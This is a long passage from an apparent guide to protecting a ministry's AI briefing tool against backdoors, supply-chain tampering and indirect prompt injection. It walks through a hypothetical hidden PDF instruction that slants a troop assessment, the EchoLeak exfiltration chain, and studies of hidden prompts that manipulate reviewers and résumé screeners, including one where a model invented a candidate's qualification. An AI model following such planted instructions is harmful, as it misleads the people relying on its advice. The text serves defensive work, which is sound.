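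The last safeguard is to limit what the model is trusted to judge. A backdoor like the Varden one does most harm where the model weighs evidence and nobody can check its conclusion against a known answer. For the border briefing, the ministry could let the tool find passages, translate them and quote them exactly, since an officer can compare a quotation with its source in seconds. It could bar the tool from stating how likely the troops are to leave, how much confidence that estimate deserves, or whether a company is reliable, and have the desk officer write those sentences instead. A slanted model could still leave out an awkward passage about Varden, so for items that affect the talks the officer should also run a keyword search of the cables without using the model.

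## Controlling the supplier, the software and the updates

The briefings a ministry gets from an AI model can change even if the model doesn't, because all of the model's input passes through software that other people write, run and edit.

The most direct way to interfere is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that go before every question. One added line can slant every item about the border, and the desk officer would not see why, because these tools seldom display their system prompt. A change to search ranking is even harder to notice. If an update ranks recent documents slightly higher, the attaché's week-old cable may drop from third place to ninth and be left out when the model receives only the top eight passages.

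Connectors are small programs that link the tool to email, the cable archive or the web. Anyone who controls one can drop or alter documents on their way to the model. Developers also build the tool from software packages, ready-made code that they download from public libraries. The company that hosts the tool can read and change whatever passes through its computers. A supplier can also replace the model without changing its name or telling anybody.

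Honest suppliers change all these things during ordinary maintenance, so a ministry that notices a softer tone in its briefings has to find out what changed before it can ask whether anyone meant harm.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

Musk's company xAI runs a version of Grok that answers questions in public posts on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, someone edited the bot's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The bot began answering innocuous questions with material about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. On Thursday night, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and violated its policies, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*.

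Whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out that the company did not name the person. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the public code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

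A government office that used the bot on X could have seen the strange answers on Wednesday. But xAI had not published the bot's prompt, so the office could not have seen the edit to it and would have waited more than a day and a half for xAI to explain the cause. An office that reached Grok through its own software, with its own system prompt, may have noticed nothing, because xAI's explanation covers only the bot on X.

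The edit to Grok's prompt came to light because it spilled into answers on unrelated subjects. An instruction that applied only to questions about one river crossing would have caused no public embarrassment and given a monitoring team little to notice. Publishing the prompts helps, but outsiders cannot confirm that the bot is running the text on GitHub. Even a known edit can leave doubt about which answers it affected. xAI did not clarify whether the same change also led Grok to question the Holocaust death toll, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

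### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free package that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single interface. Developers download it more than 95 million times a month, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). A ministry's tool that used one model for translation and another for drafting might well send both kinds of request through LiteLLM.

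The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that developers use to scan their software for security flaws. A group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy on 19 March 2026. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated build process, which let the attackers obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python packages.

According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Thirteen minutes later they published 1.82.8, which added a file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts. At 11:48, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack because a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their system crashed. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that PyPI blocked the package after the malicious versions had been available for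 about three hours.

The malware searched for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud accounts, and installed a program that contacted a remote server for further instructions. The published accounts describe theft but no altered answers. But LiteLLM handles every prompt and reply that developers route through it, so an attacker who controls it could rewrite either. An attacker could also use the stolen keys to access a ministry's document collection or edit its system prompt.

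A careful customer could have spotted the problem at 10:39. Neither version had a matching release in the project's public code on GitHub (asadani, 2026, *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack*), and software can check for one automatically before installing anything. Other customers had to wait for the researchers' warning. The next day, at least one government body, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026), issued its own notice naming the two versions. A ministry whose supplier hosted the tool would have had no evidence on its own machines, so it would have had to ask whether any of the supplier's systems had installed LiteLLM during those three hours, and to trust the answer.

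Public discovery took only 69 minutes, but it depended on the attackers' mistake. If the malware had run quietly, the malicious versions might have stayed available for much longer.

### Models from rival states

xAI and LiteLLM's developers both presented themselves as victims of somebody else's act. A ministry also has to consider the supplier's own interests. A wish to stay on good terms with its home government, for example, could affect how its model describes a dispute.

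In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for this kind of slant. It compared them with American models on 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, NIST reported. One of them, V3.1, did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A ministry that tested such a model only in English could therefore underestimate the slant in briefings based on questions asked in Chinese.

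CAISI also tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, would follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to do so than agents running on the American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safety rules, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. The first result is more worrying for an advisory tool, because a stranger could plant such instructions in a document, while jailbreaking usually requires a user who wants to misbehave.

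The newer results are less one-sided. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. It found the model's safeguards and security mixed, but potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than those of the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. According to NIST, Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, so buyers have to check which version an evaluation covers.

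The scope of an evaluation also depends on who ran the model. For its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI ran the model itself on cloud computers, so its results apply to the model's weights. A ministry that used DeepSeek's own website would also be exposed to the company's system prompt, search and hosting.

CAISI also has an interest in the results, because it belongs to a government that wants American models to win. The large security differences it found are hard to dismiss for that reason alone. But a test that counts Chinese Communist Party narratives cannot show whether an American model favours US government positions, so a European or Asian ministry would need to write its own questions to test for that.

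### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic, an American AI company, a supply-chain risk. The company's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for many purposes, including analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formally made in early March under two laws.

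The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He argued that the department would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases, and that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the company's contract terms constrained the military beyond what the law required, and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Government lawyers later cited Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the general commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

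Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The company said it kept the two restrictions because AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and because domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

Two courts reached opposite results under the two laws. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin threw out the designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government's lawyers no longer relied on the remote-access argument and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. They argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update.

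On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read a broader law, passed in 2018, as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. On Anthropic's point about remote access, it noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber". It also found that the Pentagon acted because of the refused contract term, not because of Anthropic's views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reasoning that "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage" and so requires deception, which an openly stated restriction does not involve.

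On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in place. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it.

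On the public evidence, the designation was only a weak indicator of the risk of manipulated advice. The majority was right that each new version gives the developer a chance to change how the model behaves, but every developer of a closed model has that chance, including those that replaced Anthropic. Anthropic stood out because it openly refused a contract term, whereas a supplier that planned to slant briefings in secret would have good reason to sign whatever the customer wanted. The Pentagon's argument about availability was stronger, because a commander has reason to avoid a tool that might refuse a task during an operation. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another vendor. A foreign ministry deciding whether to trust Claude's assessment of a border crossing would learn little from the designation or from its absence on a rival product.

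### Controls over changes, and what they cost

According to Lin's order, when a new Claude model is due to replace an old one on Pentagon systems, cloud providers and the department test it before anyone approves it for operational use, and Anthropic does not supervise the evaluation. This practice is worth copying, and a ministry can work up to it by adding controls in the following sequence.

**A parts list** names every software package and its version, the model, the connectors, the hosting companies and the people who can edit each. With this list, the ministry could have found out within minutes on 24 March whether its tool contained LiteLLM. Software can generate most of the list, so making it takes little work, but someone has to update it with every release. Suppliers of hosted tools may resist listing their internal systems.

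With **fixed versions**, the tool installs only the exact releases on that list. For a hosted model, the contract should specify a dated version, because the supplier can attach a product name to a newer model. The ministry goes without improvements for a while and may have to pay the supplier to keep an old version running.

**Signed updates** extend the signature check on model weights to the software and the system prompt. Signing costs little, but somebody has to guard the keys. The LiteLLM attackers held genuine publishing credentials, so if the same build process had added signatures automatically, those might have looked valid too. Suppliers should keep the signing key on a separate system and require two people to approve each release, though this slows releases.

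**Keeping the ministry's own copy of the system prompt** guards against a change like the one at xAI. Ideally the ministry holds the master copy and the tool loads it from there each morning. If the supplier only sends a copy, the ministry still has to trust that the tool is running the same text. Suppliers may treat their prompts as trade secrets, so the main difficulty is negotiating the arrangement. Changes to the ministry's copy also need approval from two people, since an insider there could edit it as easily as one at the supplier.

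The contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes to the model, prompt, search ranking, connectors and hosting. Two weeks' notice would give the ministry time to test a change, and emergency changes would need same-day notice. The supplier will probably charge for keeping the old arrangement running in the meantime. A dishonest supplier can ignore the clause, but the ministry can then act on an unannounced change as a breach of contract.

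Retesting after each change is likely to be the largest recurring cost. The ministry could keep forty past questions with the exact documents that went with them, and run each question ten times before and after the change, producing 800 answers. Software can flag answers whose confidence level or cited sources changed, but officers who know the subject have to read the flagged answers, which may take several days.

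**A second supplier** takes the most work to set up. It lets the ministry switch if it loses confidence in the first, and compare answers from two models. But it needs its own contract, connections and security approval, and Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance alone took 18 months. Switching is slow even for a customer with alternatives. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. More than six months later it had still not finished moving its classified work, which it planned to complete by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

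### Fixed versions and urgent patches

Keeping software on fixed versions conflicts with the usual security advice to install patches quickly. Once a developer publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then look for customers who have not installed it. A ministry that tests every patch for two weeks is exposed during that time, but one that installs every update immediately could have installed the malicious LiteLLM release within minutes.

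The ministry can avoid much of the conflict by treating the tool's components separately. A deployed model does not change by itself, and according to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot patch Claude like conventional software but has to train a new model to replace the old one. The ministry can therefore usually keep the model, system prompt and search ranking fixed until it has finished its tests. Delay still carries a risk, because a newer model may be better at resisting malicious instructions.

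Software packages need a faster schedule. For routine releases, waiting a few days lets other users discover a bad version first, and even one day would have avoided the LiteLLM attack. A wait of a few days would not help against malware that stayed dormant for a month. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the ministry should install the patch the same day. Before installing it, staff should check that it matches the project's public code and try it on a copy of the tool that holds no real passwords or documents. A short set of test questions can show whether the briefing still works, and the full retest can follow.

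The ministry should decide in advance who may use this emergency route and limit it to the patch itself. Otherwise a supplier could avoid the tests by calling a new model or a rewritten system prompt an urgent security fix. If a flaw is serious and no patch is ready, the safest choice may be to switch off the affected connector, or the whole tool, and have the desk officer write the border item from the cables by hand.

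## Stopping documents from giving the assistant instructions

An AI advisory tool reads documents written by strangers and may follow instructions in them. Through this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, a ministry can receive a manipulated briefing even if its model is sound, its supplier is honest and its set of software does not change.

### Why a model cannot keep data and instructions apart

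Websites had a similar weakness called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Many sites built each command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could make the database run it. Developers solved the problem with parameterised queries, which define the command first and pass the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs that text as a command.

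*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same fix does not work for language models. SQL has a strict grammar, so software can tell exactly where a command ends and data begins, but ordinary language has no such grammar. Developers train models to follow requests, and a request to keep an item short reads the same whether the head of department or a stranger wrote it.

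Labels that mark where a document starts and stops are just more tokens in the same context, so they can influence the model's answer but cannot control it. For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever remove the flaw completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without one.

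A later paper, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), supports this view. It proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation without enforcing any separation, as current models do. This is because the model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, untrusted text enters the calculations that determine the model's behaviour, and no finite amount of training can cover the infinite ways to word an instruction. The proof doesn't set a minimum for how often attacks succeed, so a defence could still make them rare. It also wouldn't apply to a future design with separate channels for instructions and data.

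### From an attachment to the minister's briefing

Suppose the neighbour's intelligence service poses as a freight association and emails the foreign ministry a four-page position paper on lorry traffic at the disputed crossing. A clerk opens the PDF, sees tables of freight volumes and files it. The tool's mail connector adds the attachment to the collection.

Software then extracts the text for the model. A PDF stores its text separately from the page's appearance, so the extracted text can include words a human reader cannot see. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested this with white text on a white background and text too small to notice. The ChatGPT website, a widely used extraction library and a document reader from the company Mistral all passed on the hidden words. Google's Gemini website did not, and neither did Mistral's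 reader when it worked from pictures of the pages.

The software cuts the paper into passages. The attack works only if the search returns the passage containing the hidden instruction, so the attacker places the instruction beside a paragraph that names the crossing and mentions military traffic. The next morning the desk officer asks what has changed at the crossing, and that passage is among the eight best matches.

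The context now holds the ministry's standing instructions, the officer's question, seven honest passages and one hostile one. The attachment contains hidden text instructing any assistant that reads it to present the deployment as routine. In a cable among the honest passages, the defence attaché reports that engineers have poured concrete foundations. Without the attachment, the tool would have written that the foundations suggest the troops mean to stay. Instead, its draft says that the activity is consistent with a seasonal exercise and should end this week.

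The draft can cite the neighbour's defence ministry and a news agency for this without mentioning the freight paper. When the desk officer checks two of the cited sources, both support the sentence. Unlike a planted source, the freight paper may contain no false statement about the troops. It causes harm by changing how the model treats the other seven passages, including the attaché's.

### EchoLeak

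In 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs showed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. They named the flaw EchoLeak. If an attacker sent an employee a single crafted email, Copilot could leak other material from its context without the employee clicking on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several defences. The email evaded Microsoft's classifier for injection attempts and the software that removes links from answers. The attack then sent the data out through an image that loads automatically and a Microsoft Teams service that the security policy trusted.

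Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that no attackers had accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, but it affected a product that offices were already using, and the flaw remained open for months after Aim Labs reported it.

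Most of the steps in the attack chain were there to get data out of the company. An attacker who wants to change a briefing can skip those steps, because the tool itself delivers the altered sentence to the official. Blocking links and images would stop this kind of theft but would not protect the minister's two-page briefing.

### Documents that change their own assessment

The best evidence on altered judgements comes from academic peer review, where some reviewers paste a paper into a chatbot and ask for its opinion. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that a July 2025 audit found 18 preprints (papers posted online before review) with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Many of the instructions asked for a favourable assessment.

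Keuper measured whether such instructions work. He took 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had ten models review each one, with no added instruction, with one asking for high scores, and with one asking for low scores. Human reviewers had given 43% of their ratings at "borderline accept" or better. For six of the models, the share of ratings at that level was:

| Model | No instruction | Asked for high scores | Asked for low scores |
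|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The last column is the most informative, because most models already rated papers so highly that a request for praise could add little. Five of the ten models went from accepting at least half of the papers to accepting none. Three hardly reacted, but they were also bad at following the reviewer's own instructions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave ratings that were not on the scale in 70% of its reviews. Keuper suspects that models are easy to manipulate because they are good at following instructions precisely. If so, a ministry that chose a weaker model for safety would also get a less useful one.

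The added instructions had little effect on each review's summary of the paper. This is only slightly reassuring for an advisory tool, because the instructions asked for different scores, not different summaries. Keuper also compared the overall similarity of the texts, which one changed sentence would barely affect.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from five developers on 898 papers, using a font that displays ordinary words on the page while software extracts a hidden instruction. A single instruction raised low-scoring papers to acceptance level in a substantial share of cases, though the effect varied sharply between model families. The wording of the user's request may also matter. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes a small test in which hidden prompts had no effect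 when the user explicitly asked for criticism. A desk officer could easily do the same by also asking for the strongest evidence that the troops will stay.

*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) shows how a manipulated model justifies its advice. Wirth asked two versions of the Qwen 3 30B model, one that answers directly and one that reasons in writing first, to recommend one of three invented applicants for a data science job in Mannheim. Both chose Anika Sharma, who had a doctorate and the required skills. Wirth then hid text in the CV of Jonas Becker, a former supermarket cashier with a business degree, telling the model to select him and make the others look bad. Both versions then recommended Becker.

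The direct version credited Becker with Python experience that his CV did not mention, which anyone who checked the CV would notice. The reasoning version relied on true facts, arguing that Becker, as a native German speaker, would fit in best in Mannheim and that Sharma's research was too narrow. In the border briefing, the equivalent would be a draft that passes a fact-check because it correctly reports low water and two previous autumn exercises, but gives them too much weight.

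Wirth also tried a more convoluted hidden text that told the model to present specific weaknesses as strengths. The reasoning version followed it so literally that its letter said one weak skill was "reframed as" a strength, which would have alerted a human reader. The study shows that these attacks can work, but Wirth gives no success rates or repeat counts, so we can't tell how often they do.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of inserted instructions on a simpler task, ranking job applicants. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini rank ten equally qualified applicants 100 times, with one sentence added to one résumé. When that sentence was an instruction to rank the applicant first, the résumé rose about 4.1 places on DeepSeek and 2.4 on GPT-4o-mini. A sentence of plain praise worked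 just as well on DeepSeek but gained only 0.6 places on GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers mixed strong and weak applicants, an instruction in a weak applicant's résumé raised it 6.5 places on DeepSeek.

The advantage shrank as more applicants added such text, and nearly disappeared on DeepSeek when about 80% did. A foreign ministry is likely to face one hostile document among many honest ones, so it would not get this protection. The briefing is also easiest to manipulate when the evidence is evenly balanced, because a small bias can then change its conclusion, and these are the questions where the minister most needs help.

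Unlike the experiments above, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how the advice affected users' decisions. GPT-5 acted as a personal assistant, and six other language-model setups played the users. Each user had to choose among three options, and the provider of one option controlled only the text about its own product. With 144 cases per condition, hidden instructions in that text raised the share of users who chose the product in all 18 combinations of user model and test environment. In the environment with the largest effect, the average share rose from 9.5% to 86.9%.

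The provider knew nothing about the users, but its text told the assistant to connect the product to whatever the assistant knew about them. In two of the three environments, this instruction had a far larger effect than offers of follow-up help. In a separate replay, simulated users accepted 90.7% of proposals that correctly matched the product to their needs, at an average of 338 words, and 60.5% of unmatched ones that ran to 970 words, so extra length did not make up for the missing match. An attacker who has never met the minister could use the same method, leaving the tool to fit the argument to what it knows of the minister's concerns. Real ministers may be harder to persuade than simulated users. The products also always met the users' core requirements, so the results concern choices between plausible options.

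### Filters and false alarms

Most organisations begin with a filter. The simplest kind blocks documents containing known attack phrases, but David C warns against relying on it because attackers can keep rewording their instructions to avoid those phrases. A detector is a more flexible filter, usually a small model that scores each document for signs of injected instructions before the main model reads it.

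Detectors can look better in tests than they are. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, which separated hostile from honest text perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of attacks in another set. It missed all of them after the attackers made a trivial adjustment.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hostile documents are rare. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is hostile, and the detector catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The share of alarms that are correct is:

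(0.001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

A ministry that takes in 100,000 documents would receive 100 hostile ones and 99,900 honest ones. The detector would flag 90 of the hostile documents, miss ten, and wrongly flag 4,995 honest ones. Staff would have to examine about 56 flagged documents for each attack they found, and they would soon stop looking carefully. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of honest documents.

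The ministry could instead automatically withhold every flagged document from the tool while keeping the document available to staff. That avoids the queue but removes 5% of legitimate material from the briefings, possibly including the attaché's cable. Applying the rule only to documents from outside the government would limit the loss.

A newer kind of detector checks which instructions the model is about to follow. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, which makes a reasoning model list these instructions. Ordinary software then traces each one to its place in the context. If an instruction came from an untrusted document, the software alerts the user or masks the passage and runs the model again. In one test on web tasks, with attackers who adapted to the defence, IntentGuard cut the attack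 success rate from 100% to 8.5% on one model and from 72.6% to 10.9% on another.

Kang and colleagues report no false positives and almost no loss of usefulness in their tests. The method adds little computation, but it requires control over the model's reasoning text, so it suits a ministry that runs its own model better than one that rents a hosted model. It also depends on the model listing its intentions faithfully.

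The ministry can avoid much of the guesswork about hidden text by having the tool read pictures of the pages, as the Gemini website appeared to do in Keuper's test. The tool then receives roughly what a person would see, which removes the attacker's easiest way of hiding text from the staff who file the document. Software could also compare the text in the picture with the text in the file and hold back documents where they differ substantially. Reading pictures takes more computing, introduces some misread words, and doesn't stop an instruction in plain sight on page 31 of an annex.

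### Training the model and marking the text

Developers also train models to rank instructions. They show the model many examples in which a document contains a command and the correct answer ignores it, so that the model learns to put the supplier's and user's instructions first. A method called StruQ separates instructions and data into two channels and trains the model to follow only commands in the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that this requires retraining and a modified interface, which may be impractical for customers of closed models. Those customers depend on the training the supplier has done.

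Marking untrusted text takes much less work and computation, only a few lines of code and a few more tokens. The software wraps each document in tags or alters its formatting, and the model has standing instructions to treat everything inside the marks as information only. David C says this can make injection harder, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) stresses that the marks are not a hard security boundary.

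Filters, training and marking had looked strong when tested against fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues then tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, and that more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Commercial models have improved, but their resistance varies with the setting and the number of attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a strong attack worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rival models had rates as high as 92%. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026.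 When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With the safeguards, they succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. A ministry considering a newer model should ask for attack success rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts in a setting like its own, because the coding and computer-use figures do not measure how often a document could slant a summary.

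The rates for repeated attempts matter because sending another document takes almost no effort. A foreign service can publish a hundred web pages about the crossing. It will rarely see the resulting briefing, which makes it harder to learn from failures, but it can use its own subscription to practise on the same commercial model until an attack works.

### Isolated readers and fixed plans

Since a model may follow instructions in a hostile document, some designers limit what such a document can affect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several such designs. In one, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools such as email or search, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them, either in labelled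 containers that the privileged model cannot open or in a format too limited to carry an instruction, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer.

In the border briefing, the tool could start a separate reader for each of the eight documents. Each reader would fill in a fixed form with the date of the observation and "yes", "no" or "not mentioned" for tents, bridging equipment, foundations and supply dumps. The software would add the document's origin from its own records. If instructions in the freight paper take control of its reader, that form will have "no" for foundations, but the form for the attaché's cable will still have "yes". The drafting model will receive all eight forms, including the conflicting answers.

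This design protects the other seven documents, which none of the filters could guarantee. It requires eight extra model runs and loses some detail. For example, a reader with a fixed form cannot report that officers have enrolled their children in the village school if the form has no box for it. A free-text box would let the reader report this, but it would also let instructions in a document reach the assistant again.

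CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines isolation with a fixed plan. The privileged model receives only the user's question and writes a short program to answer it. For the briefing, the program might search the collection, have the quarantined model summarise each result, assemble the summaries and save the page in the desk officer's folder. Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. Nothing in the documents can add a step, because the steps were fixed before the tool opened them.

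The software also tags every piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before any step with consequences, such as sending an email, it checks the tags against the ministry's rules. A summary that draws on a secret cable could not go to an outside address, even if the program included a step to email it there.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no attack succeeded under its definition of success. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues. They add that the CaMeL paper demonstrated two ways information could still leak from the system.

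Progent, a related system, checks each action against a list of permissions and can be added to an existing tool. Narisetty and colleagues tested it three times with a small open model. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system called the model about 15 times as often. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of security, but they acknowledge that testing one weak attack on one weak model proves little. Designs that enforce rules outside the model have not yet been tested against the range of adaptive attacks that defeated the 12 earlier defences.

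### When the summary is the target

CaMeL and similar designs stop unauthorised actions, but a briefing can be altered without one. The ministry wants the tool to search, summarise and save a page. If the freight paper distorts the summary, the program still runs as planned and every permission check passes.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges this. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it explicitly excludes attacks whose only effect is on text, such as a document that produces a misleading summary of itself. Debenedetti, Fabian and Tramèr, who worked on CaMeL, also helped write *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which describes an assistant that emails the day's calendar to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another email, but it can alter the message in any way. Kang and colleagues make the same criticism of such designs,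 using misinformation in an email summary as their example.

The problem also affects the individual facts that pass through a plan. *SPA* (2026) points out that a payment plan can run in the intended order but use an attacker's account number, even if the attacker gives no explicit instruction. In a briefing, the equivalent value might be the date the troops will leave.

A benchmark built around actions can therefore falsely reassure a ministry. In the Progent test, attacks on calendar and email tasks failed every time, even with no defence. In one case that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the model read a hidden instruction to forward a security code and delete an email, ignored it, and correctly answered a question about appointments. The model kept to its task of summarising, but an instruction to summarise differently would not have required it to leave that task.

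Fixed plans are still worthwhile if the tool can send messages, open other files or search secret collections, because they would make a theft like EchoLeak much harder. For a tool that only reads and drafts, the separate readers with fixed forms give more protection, since a hostile document can then distort only the report of its own contents. An attacker can do the same by writing a false document with no instruction in it, so injection then gives the attacker little extra power.

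The ministry can also test how much each document affects a draft. Software could draft the border item nine times, once with all eight passages and once with each passage left out in turn. If removing the freight paper changes "should end this week" to "appears to be permanent", the desk officer has a reason to open the file. The attaché's cable may change the draft as much because it contains the best evidence, so this result alone is not a reason to distrust a document. Nine drafts take nine times as much computing as one, which is practical for a few items a day.

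David C advises that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would be allowed to do. A model that reads a stranger's attachment should therefore have no access to secret cables or outgoing email. He also recommends keeping enough of the model's inputs and outputs to spot suspicious activity, since attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may be noticed before one succeeds.

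These measures make an injected sentence less likely and easier to trace, but one may still get through. The foreign ministry could accept that risk in a summary of freight volumes, but not in the estimate of when the troops will leave, which is another reason to have the desk officer write that estimate.

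## Dealing with planted and poisoned sources

A false document can mislead an advisory tool without giving it any instructions. Suppose a neighbouring country's intelligence service plants a false report on a regional news site, saying that a column of army engineers drove away from a border crossing on Tuesday night. In fact, nobody has left. On Wednesday, the day before border talks, a desk officer asks the tool whether any soldiers have left the crossing. Five of the eight passages its search returns are news articles derived from the planted report, so the tool drafts a line saying that several sources confirm a partial withdrawal.

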